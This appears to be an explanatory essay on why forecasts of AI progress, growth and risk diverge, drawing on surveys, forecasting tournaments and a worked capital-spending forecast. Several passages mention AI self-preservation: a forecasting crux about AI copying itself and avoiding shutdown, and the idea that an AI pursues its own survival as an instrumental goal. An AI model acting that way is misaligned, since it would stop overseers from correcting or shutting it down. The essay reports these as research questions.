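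On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate 47% and rapid 14%. The groups' forecasts hardly differed. Economists put the combined chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%, AI experts at 62%, superforecasters at 55% and the public at 59%.

The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly US economic growth, first with no assumption about AI and then assuming rapid AI progress.

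| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups' forecasts move further apart when they all assume rapid AI progress, which suggests that the pace of AI is not their main disagreement. For the late 2040s, the highest and lowest medians are 0.5 percentage points apart without that assumption and 1.8 points apart with it. Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist expects only 3.3% to 3.5%, so becoming certain of it would not be enough to raise an economist's forecast from 2.5% to Amodei's 10–15%.

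A later survey had a similar result. In February 2026 the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the questions, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the figure in the original study. The median growth forecast up to 2030 was still 2.5%. The respondents were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but doubling the odds of rapid progress evidently doesn't have to change a growth forecast much.

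In explaining their forecasts, economists most often wrote that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to noticeably raise productivity. They also expected trade wars, an ageing population and lower immigration to offset some of AI's benefits, and shortages of power and chips to limit its use. According to Karger and colleagues, participants whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth instead expected scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all of these obstacles.

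Economists forecast 3.5% growth, but they also expected substantial changes in work and wealth. With rapid progress, their median forecast was that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about ten million lost jobs. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of US wealth, up from 71% in 2023. They were also much less sure of themselves. Their median range for growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7%, with a one-in-ten chance of growth below that range and a one-in-ten chance of growth above it.

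Economists and the public made similar forecasts but supported different policies. Only 14% of economists supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public, even though the public expected slightly more people to stay in the workforce. Disagreement about AI policy is therefore poor evidence that the two sides have different forecasts.

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 147, or 3%, finished the survey. They had hoped for about 50 famous economists but got two. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled everyone's answers towards them.

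### Splitting the disagreement into parts

Karger and colleagues also measured how much each kind of disagreement matters by splitting up the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of all the outcomes that forecasters consider possible. In an invented example with two pairs of forecasters, each of the four people thinks growth could easily be a percentage point above or below their central forecast in any scenario.

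The first pair disagree only about the pace of AI. Both expect growth of 4% if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%.

The second pair disagree only about AI's effects. Both give rapid progress a 20% chance, but one expects growth of 3% if it happens and 1.5% otherwise, while the other expects 5% and 2.5%.

In both pairs, the average chance of rapid progress is 20%, and the average growth forecast is 4% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The calculation has four steps.

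1. Square each person's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario. It is one point for everyone, so this part is 1² = 1 for both pairs.
2. Measure how far apart the two people are within each scenario. The first pair agree, so this part is 0. In the second pair, each person is 1 point from the average if progress is rapid and 0.5 otherwise, which gives 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.40.
3. Measure each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen. For someone who gives rapid progress a chance of p, this is p × (1 − p) × 2², where 2 is the gap in growth between the scenarios. It averages 0.60 for the first pair and is 0.64 for the second.
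4. Measure the disagreement about the odds. In the first pair, each person is 10 percentage points from the average, which gives 0.1² × 2² = 0.04. The second pair agree, so this part is 0.

The table turns these numbers into shares of the total and adds the real result for economists.

| Source of variation | Pair who disagree about pace | Pair who disagree about effects | Economists, growth to 2030 |
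|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 61% | 49% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 0% | 20% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 37% | 31% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the odds of each scenario | 2% | 0% | 0.3% |

The economists look much more like the second pair. Most of the variation is each economist's own uncertainty, but where they disagree, they disagree about effects. Converting the shares back into percentage points makes the difference easier to judge. The total spread was 1.49 points, so the typical distances from the average are

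Disagreement about effects: 1.49 × √0.161 = 0.60 points

Disagreement about pace: 1.49 × √0.003 = 0.08 points

The pattern was the same for employment and wealth, for 2050, and for the other groups.

The method understates disagreement about pace because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios, since participants gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for their overall forecast. It therefore counts disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about effects. Economists disagreed widely on this: the middle half gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%, a typical distance from the average of about 32 percentage points. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart, so the disagreement moves a growth forecast by about 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.19 points, which is more than 0.08 but well below 0.60.

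Each scenario also bundles many abilities together. Two people who assume rapid progress may picture AI with different abilities, in which case some of their disagreement about its effects would be about what AI can do. Karger and colleagues think this problem is small, because most of those who departed from the scenario did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

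The result also depends on whom they asked. Disagreement about the odds matters little when everyone thinks rapid progress would add only a point or two to growth. If the first invented pair both expected growth of 20% with rapid progress, a figure GATE might produce, the last step would give 0.1² × 18² = 3.24 instead of 0.04, about eighty times as much. Among people who accept such models, the main question is when the AI will arrive, and Cunningham's conclusion is probably right for them. It fails for economists, and it can't explain why they disagree with those modellers.

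### Two attempts at persuasion

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, months of argument did little to bring superforecasters and AI experts closer together. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports their forecasts on one question, the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The AI experts' median began and ended at 25%, while the superforecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5%, so the experts' estimate went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

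The participants had dozens of other questions to answer, so they may not have spent enough time on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. "Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of the worried participants were domain experts.

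Over eight weeks, participants spent between 25 and 100 hours each on reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions explained little of even the worried group's change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4.

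Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. Different expectations about whether very capable AI will arrive don't explain it either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a steep fall in wellbeing. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of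 a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

### The questions that would change their minds

The institute asked participants for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said demonstrations would move them. The worried group would be reassured if the answer was no, because AI would have improved for years without becoming dangerous in this way.

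Another question that mattered to both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, but their lists otherwise had little in common. The worried group's best questions were mostly about research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were mostly about deadly new technologies and AI that tries to gain power in harmful ways. Learning about AI's economic effects and its progress on many ordinary abilities, which take up much of the public debate, would have changed neither group's views much.

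Even the METR question would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5%. That sounds feeble, but no single question can be expected to do much. The institute gives the example of a worried forecaster who starts at 25% and considers a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and the opposite answer would raise it to 29.7%:

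0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The average of the estimates a forecaster might hold after learning the answer to a yes-or-no question, weighted by how likely each answer is, has to equal the starting estimate, because anyone who already expects to become less worried should be less worried now. Either answer can still change the estimate a great deal.

Most of the questions have deadlines in 2030, and none of the leading ones appears to have an official answer yet. The METR question can be resolved before its deadline only if the answer is "yes".

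### If AI speeds up AI research

Perhaps all of these disagreements depend on whether AI will soon do AI research. If it does, progress could accelerate so much that the effects of AI would be very different. METR explored this in a 2025 pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting.

Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. This meant that effective compute, which includes better algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then estimated the chance again, assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

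One piece of evidence would have removed most of the disagreement about acceleration, and nearly all of the change was in the superforecasters' forecasts. Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also said that demonstrations would persuade them. But seeing AI beat people at day-long research tasks would have changed neither group's forecasts much, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

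METR also found that this explanation has limits. Its survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median probability for each event was below 0.5%, while the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to assume that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but a gap remained. The superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would still prevent such events. The exact figures mean little because the survey had only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand or more, but the pattern matches the one among economists.

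Forecasters also disagree about how close AI is to the decisive ability. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that most tests of AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, where progress has been fast. In their first tests on open-ended research problems, leading AI agents wrote papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. That is a good reason to doubt a forecast based only on checkable tasks. But the result applies only to the agents tested, and Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the tests with better models.

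### Bottlenecks and slow institutions

Kapoor and colleagues explain the disagreement by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only AI's power seriously, because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people treat existing institutions as fixed and expect AI to fit in around them.

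Medicine is the main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but those drugs must still go through years of clinical trials. So two people can agree about AI's ability to discover drugs and still disagree by a decade about when patients will benefit.

This account fits the evidence on growth better than the others. Economists gave slow adoption as their main reason for expecting modest growth, and most of their disagreement was about effects. The account also explains why AI has improved much faster than forecasters expected while GDP and employment have hardly responded.

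However, bottlenecks delay only those who have to pass through them. Spending on AI has soared because a few firms could buy without waiting for the rest of the economy. Criminals can also use AI to break into a bank without waiting for regulators. Slow institutions are therefore a strong reason to expect modest growth, but a much weaker reason to expect little harm. Institutions can also change. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing. If they could, a forecast that treats today's trials as permanent will underestimate the speed of progress.

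### Weak arguments and strong starting beliefs

Asterisk Magazine's essay, by a sceptic of explosive growth, offers a simpler explanation. People start with beliefs formed over a lifetime, almost none of it spent on evidence about AI, and the arguments on both sides are too weak to change them. The essay's example is a 2026 model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, in which economic growth passes 20% a year and keeps rising under some assumptions but stays ordinary under others. Someone who already finds one set of assumptions more plausible will learn little from the model.

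The standard rule for changing one's mind shows how strong an argument would have to be:

New odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true / chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose one forecaster in the tournament puts the probability of explosive growth at 2.5% and another, from the other group, puts it at 25%. If both saw evidence twice as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that isn't, the first would move to 4.9% and the second to 40%. Both would have reasoned correctly, but they would still be far apart. To reach 25%, the first forecaster would need evidence 13 times as likely in one world as in the other, and nothing in the debate so far is nearly that strong.

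The essay acknowledges that this explanation may be circular, because calling an argument weak may mean only that it failed to persuade. The tournament results don't fit the explanation perfectly either. Weak evidence should move both groups slightly in the same direction, but superforecasters halved their estimate while AI experts kept theirs. Perhaps the superforecasters found one another's arguments more persuasive than the experts', since they had spent the first round of discussion in teams of their own.

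Starting beliefs also lead to predictions, so people can test them without first settling the argument. The belief that the world changes slowly seems to have made superforecasters less accurate than domain experts about AI's abilities in the 2022 tournament. But people who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026 have been right. Each side's starting belief has so far led to good forecasts on one of these subjects, which helps to explain why neither side feels much pressure to give it up.

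### Unfamiliar arguments

Some people who worry about AI think sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI and found some support for this. Only 21% had a fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would also seek things that help it reach that goal, such as its own survival. People who knew the term were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Of those who knew "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

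The link is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Around 10% of those invited answered, and about a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field himself attended. These researchers knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so this small group could account for much of the correlation.

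Field also tested the explanation more directly by randomly giving participants one of four short texts, three of them warnings about powerful technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Those who read the warnings became at most slightly more worried, and the differences were too small to rule out chance. Five minutes of reading is a mild treatment, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration worked for a median of 80 hours, could explain the other side's case, and ended with a forecast of 0.12%.

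Unfamiliarity may still explain the views of researchers who have never thought about the subject, but it doesn't explain those of the well-informed people whose forecasts readers are most likely to compare. Both sides also have gaps in their knowledge, as the safety researchers in Field's survey knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine-learning methods.

### Selection, incentives and inside information

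The remaining explanations are about the forecasters themselves. How forecasters are selected clearly matters in small studies. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, and it found the worried ones through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The gap of 20% to 0.12% is between people selected for disagreeing, so it doesn't show how far apart most forecasters are.

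When Karger and colleagues instead drew their samples from publication databases, staff lists and companies, the groups' growth forecasts nearly matched, and people disagreed more within groups than between them. Profession therefore seems to explain less of the disagreement than the public debate suggests. The debate overrepresents unusual forecasts because they get more publicity, but selection can't explain why two economists from the same list disagree.

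The best way to test whether incentives affect forecasts is to check whether people give the same forecasts when they have nothing to promote. About half of the AI experts in that study worked for AI companies, and the group's median growth forecast was 2.5% up to 2030 and 5.3% for the late 2040s even with rapid progress. Both are well below the figures that Amodei and Aschenbrenner have given in public. We would expect this gap if publicity encourages high forecasts, but employees' views may differ from their leaders', and Amodei was describing what could happen. Leaders' past forecasts are better evidence, because they expected AI abilities sooner than they arrived but underestimated their own companies' revenue.

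If insiders and outsiders disagree because insiders have private information, the gap should close when that information becomes public. This happened in November 2026, when METR's study of internal data at Anthropic led several outside forecasters to bring their dates forward at once. Insiders can therefore have an advantage on questions about the next year or two. Their advantage is much smaller on questions about economic growth or risks in 2100. No AI company has private data on how hospitals will reorganise or how governments will respond to a disaster, so a leader who claims special knowledge of those things is mostly offering an opinion.

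### Questions to ask about two forecasts

More than one cause can be at work, so it helps to ask all of these questions before settling on an explanation.

1. Would the two forecasters agree if they knew exactly what AI could do in 2030? If so, they disagree about the pace of progress, and new test results should bring them together. If not, they disagree about effects, and better benchmarks won't help.
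2. Does the gap shrink when the deadline moves much later? If it does, they expect similar outcomes at different speeds.
3. What would each of them expect to happen first if the other were right? Two forecasters who name the same event but give it different odds have a factual dispute that time will settle. If neither can name an event that would change their estimate much, starting beliefs are the likelier cause.
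4. Could each explain the other's reasons well enough to satisfy the other? If one of them can't, unfamiliarity may be part of the problem.
5. How did each forecaster come to be quoted or surveyed? Compare the forecast with a broad sample of people in the same job. If it is far from their median, selection may explain why readers hear it so often.
6. What does each forecaster gain from being believed, and lose from being wrong? Look for forecasts by the same person on subjects where the rewards are different, such as AGI dates and company revenue.
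7. Does one of them have data that the other lacks, and do those data bear on the question? If they do, see whether the other forecaster moves when the data become public.

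## Deciding how much weight each forecast deserves

After working through those questions, a reader may still have two respectable forecasts that disagree. Past accuracy may be of limited help in choosing between them, because nearly all the known results come from forecasts a few years ahead at most, and people often want to know about 2040 or 2100.

### Whether a good record carries over

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants in its 2022 tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with known answers, then compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The participants' short-run accuracy therefore can't help a reader choose between the superforecasters' 0.38%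 and the AI experts' 3% for extinction caused by AI.

This result doesn't show that skill fails to carry over. Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, so the institute could only check whether accurate people lean towards one side. A real link would also be hard to detect, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose luck accounts for 70% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3. The correlation in the data would then be about

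0.3 × √0.3 = 0.16

With 169 participants, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.08, positive or negative, so 0.16 would barely stand out from chance. The questions due in 2030 will be a better test because they cover eight years instead of three.

Forecasting skill may also not carry over from one subject to another. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records on AI earned them by extending technical trends, which doesn't work for politics or culture. The main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. But he also predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, and neither happened as he expected. *AI 2027* predicted that China would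 centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

Most of Nardo's evidence comes from one forecaster, and classifying the predictions as hits or misses is partly subjective. The AI Digest's survey found a similar pattern, though, since its respondents did well on benchmarks but greatly overestimated public concern about technology. Nardo adds that politics will increasingly determine how AI develops. Technical forecasters often assume that governments won't intervene when they give a date for superhuman AI, so a reader needs someone else's estimate of the probability of intervention.

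### Two ways to average

In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the worried group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, Forecasting Research Institute figures for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The ordinary mean is

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10%

The geometric mean of the odds takes three steps. Convert each probability to odds, take the square root of their product, and convert back:

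Odds: 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and 0.0012 / 0.9988 = 0.0012

Combined odds: √(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173

Probability: 0.0173 / 1.0173 = 1.7%

With equal weights on the same two forecasts, an ordinary weighted mean gives a risk of 10%, almost six times the 1.7% from the geometric method. The worried group's weight would have to fall from 50% to 8% for the ordinary mean to give 1.7%, or rise to 85% for the geometric method to give 10%. The choice of averaging method therefore matters more here than whether superforecasters get 40% or 60% of the weight, and it deserves more attention.

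The choice matters much less for ordinary probabilities. Forecasts of 20% and 60% average 40% by the first method and 38% by the second.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* explains that the ordinary mean is right when one forecaster has a roughly correct model, the others add nothing useful, and you can't tell which is which. The mean also ensures that the probabilities of all possible outcomes still add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

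A commenter on that post built a simulation in which the geometric method does best. In it, several experts follow the same stream of news but stop at different times. Those who have seen more news tend to give more extreme probabilities, so extreme forecasts deserve extra weight, and the geometric method gives them that weight. Commenters also report that this method and the median were more accurate than the ordinary mean on resolved yes-or-no questions at Metaculus. Those questions resolved within a few years, and few involved forecasts as far apart as 20% and 0.12%.

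If forecasters have independent evidence, neither average is right. Suppose two people both start at 50% for an event, and each finds separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Each piece of evidence counts three to one against the event, so together they count nine to one against it. The combined probability is therefore 10%, lower than either forecast. People who forecast AI mostly read the same papers and news, so their evidence is rarely independent.

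For the 20% and 0.12%, the ordinary mean seems the better choice. Both groups had studied the same arguments for weeks and still disagreed about which starting belief was correct, so their disagreement resembles a choice between two models more than a difference in information. The mean is also safer for decisions. If a catastrophe would be equally bad whichever group was right, the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability, and a 50% chance that the worried group is right is enough to make that loss large. One extreme value can also dominate the geometric method, as happened with the AI Impacts survey data. If the sceptics had written 0.0001%, the mean would still be 10%, but the geometric method would give 0.05%. A reader who prefers the geometric method should at least publish both results.

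### Correcting a known lean

If a group has regularly expected progress to be too slow, a reader can adjust its dates:

Corrected wait = forecast wait / (actual progress ÷ expected progress)

In spring 2026, the LEAP experts expected the 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, or 1.2 doublings. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about seven hours, the time horizon had already doubled 2.2 times by November, 1.9 times the progress they expected. At that pace, a milestone the same experts put four years away would be 4 / 1.9 = 2.1 years away.

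That correction is based on one question, so the range also has to widen. On the five benchmarks in the AI Digest's survey, progress was between 0.6 and 1.7 times what respondents expected, with a typical value of 1.1. If the LEAP experts' errors vary as much from question to question, the corrected wait could be from 1.4 to 3.9 years. The correction makes the best guess much shorter, but a wait of almost the original four years is still possible.

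Readers can adjust a forecast of a quantity by multiplying it by the forecasters' past error. LEAP's experts expected AI to assist with 8% of US work hours in 2027, but most of the panel had underestimated the 2025 figure by a factor of 1.4. Multiplying 8% by 1.4 gives 11%, close to Todd's forecast of 12%. The median on Manifold's market *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027* was just under 10%, between the raw and adjusted figures, though only a few people traded.

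A correction based on forecasters' errors on one subject can fail on another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the same respondents were almost right about FrontierMath, underestimated revenue by a factor of 1.9, and overestimated public concern by a factor of three, so no single adjustment would have improved all three forecasts.

Corrections also go wrong when the trend changes. If a group assumes that time horizons double every seven months, dividing its forecast waits by 1.9 amounts to assuming a doubling every 3.7 months. That is about the recent rate, so the correction assumes that the recent rate will last. If progress slowed to its old pace next year, the uncorrected forecast would be more accurate.

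Forecasters may also have already corrected for their past errors. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had fixed the two mistakes that made his early forecasts too slow, and that he was more accurate afterwards. His median forecast for AI company revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may be too high. If so, a reader who multiplied it by 1.9 because forecasters had underestimated revenue the year before would get $428 billion, a much larger error. A reader can guard against this by checking when the forecast was made and whether the forecaster has changed method since the errors that the correction is based on.

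### AI systems as forecasters

Readers can now weigh forecasts by AI systems alongside those by people. The Forecasting Research Institute tests AI systems on ForecastBench, which uses some questions generated from data series such as share prices and others taken from prediction sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the questions from prediction sites.

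The comparison between Cassi's system and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it.

The superforecasting company Good Judgment argues in *Not So Fast* that the comparison is unfair because the superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. They normally work in teams and keep revising their forecasts. The AI systems answer newer questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. In February, Good Judgment had also complained that many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where fast access to data helps more than judgement.

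The best objection to treating an AI forecast as a separate opinion is that it may copy a market price. ForecastBench shows AI systems the current market price for some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. So where a market exists, an AI forecast may add little to its price, and counting both would count one opinion twice.

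Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by having people and bots compete on the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. For spring 2026, *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval from a 4.9-point lead for people to a 2.4-point lead for bots, so bots have gained on people since 2025, but it is unclear who is ahead. Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals lead "by a large margin", which was true a year earlier.

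The accuracy of an AI forecast depends heavily on which system makes it. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best and lost to the professionals by 12 points per question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

AI systems are much less proven on conditional and long-range questions, which matter most here. About a year ago, according to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Newer systems may be better, and the institute is preparing a test. It also plans to test forecasts of cause and effect using Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can replay a saved game with only one thing changed. Nobody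 has tested capable AI systems on long-range questions, because they haven't existed long enough.

AI forecasters also seem to underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters do. Alexander says that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. An AI forecast of AI progress may therefore need the same correction as a superforecaster's. A leading AI system deserves about as much weight as a skilled human panel on questions that resolve within months. Its forecasts for 2040 should count as just one more opinion, since they draw largely on what people have already written.

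### A full comparison: capital spending in 2027

Manifold's *Google, Amazon, Meta & Microsoft Total Capex for 2027* gives a usable definition of combined capital investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2027. It counts the cash capital spending that the companies report for the calendar year, excluding finance leases unless a company's guidance includes them. The outcome is fixed by 31 December 2027, though the companies publish their final accounts a few weeks later. The lease rule leaves some room for argument. Totals for the four companies in 2025 range from $410 billion to $427 billion, a gap of 4%.

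The published forecasts cover different sets of companies, but their growth rates are comparable. The table applies each growth rate to the four companies' 2026 plans, which total as much as $740 billion.

| Forecast for 2027 | As published | Growth from 2026 | For the four companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus quoted by I/O Fund | $934.5 billion, four companies | 26% | $935 billion |
| Consensus in Vanguard's chart | About $1.1 trillion, a wider group | 42% | $1,050 billion |
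| JPMorgan | $1 trillion, possibly a wider group | 25% | $925 billion |

The first and third figures come from I/O Fund, an investment research site, and the second from Vanguard. Analysts base all three largely on the same company guidance, so they count as one source. Their average is about $970 billion, which may be slightly low because Microsoft's financial year ends in June and some of its 2027 figures may cover an earlier twelve months.

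Manifold's traders expected much less, giving a total above $800 billion only a 23% chance. But the market had very few traders, and its description quotes an estimate of $620 billion for 2026 and $637 billion for 2027. The companies' plans for 2026 alone have since passed both figures. The disagreement comes from old information, and the market deserves almost no weight.

Next comes the analysts' record. Actual spending was 1.30, 1.44 and 1.44 times the consensus at the start of 2024, 2025 and 2026, or typically 1.39 times. The same error would give

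$970 billion × 1.39 = $1.35 trillion

That correction is needed only if analysts haven't already made it, and they seem mostly not to have. On average, the three forecasts imply growth of 31% in 2027, hardly more than the 20–30% that analysts expected at the start of each of the past three years. Barron's reports that analysts' estimates for 2027 have risen by an average of 183%, but much of that rise follows from higher spending in 2026.

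There are still good reasons not to apply the full correction. The three misses came from one boom, and further growth depends increasingly on lenders. FutureSearch, which makes AI forecasters, published a forecast of a 13% chance of a pullback in capital spending, partly because cancelled projects could count as a pullback if its question is read literally.

Past growth gives a starting point for the probabilities. In Vanguard's figures for 2021 to 2026, spending grew by less than 8% in one of the six years, by 8–35% in two and by more than 35% in three. Growth of 8% from $740 billion would bring spending to about $800 billion, and growth of 35% would bring it to about $1 trillion. The starting probabilities are therefore 17% for a total below $800 billion, 33% for $800 billion to $1 trillion and 50% for more than $1 trillion. Signed contracts make a sudden stop less likely than it would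 be based on past growth alone, and a high total is more likely because analysts tend to guess low. The final column below is a judgement based on all of this.

| Total for 2027 | What would have to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below $800 billion | Spending stalls or falls | 10% |
| $800 billion to $1 trillion | Analysts are about right | 25% |
| $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion | Analysts are too low, by less than usual | 35% |
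| $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion | Analysts are too low by about the usual amount | 20% |
| Above $1.4 trillion | Growth matches or exceeds that of 2026 | 10% |

The median falls in the third band. Half the probability lies below it, and the first two bands hold 35%, so it is

$1 trillion + $200 billion × (50 − 35) / 35 = $1.09 trillion

The final forecast is therefore about $1.09 trillion, with an 80% range from $800 billion to $1.4 trillion and a 65% chance of more than $1 trillion. Raising the chance of a stall from 10% to 20%, and taking the difference equally from the top two bands, lowers the median only to $1.03 trillion. The companies' guidance for 2027, due in January and February, should change the forecast by more than that.
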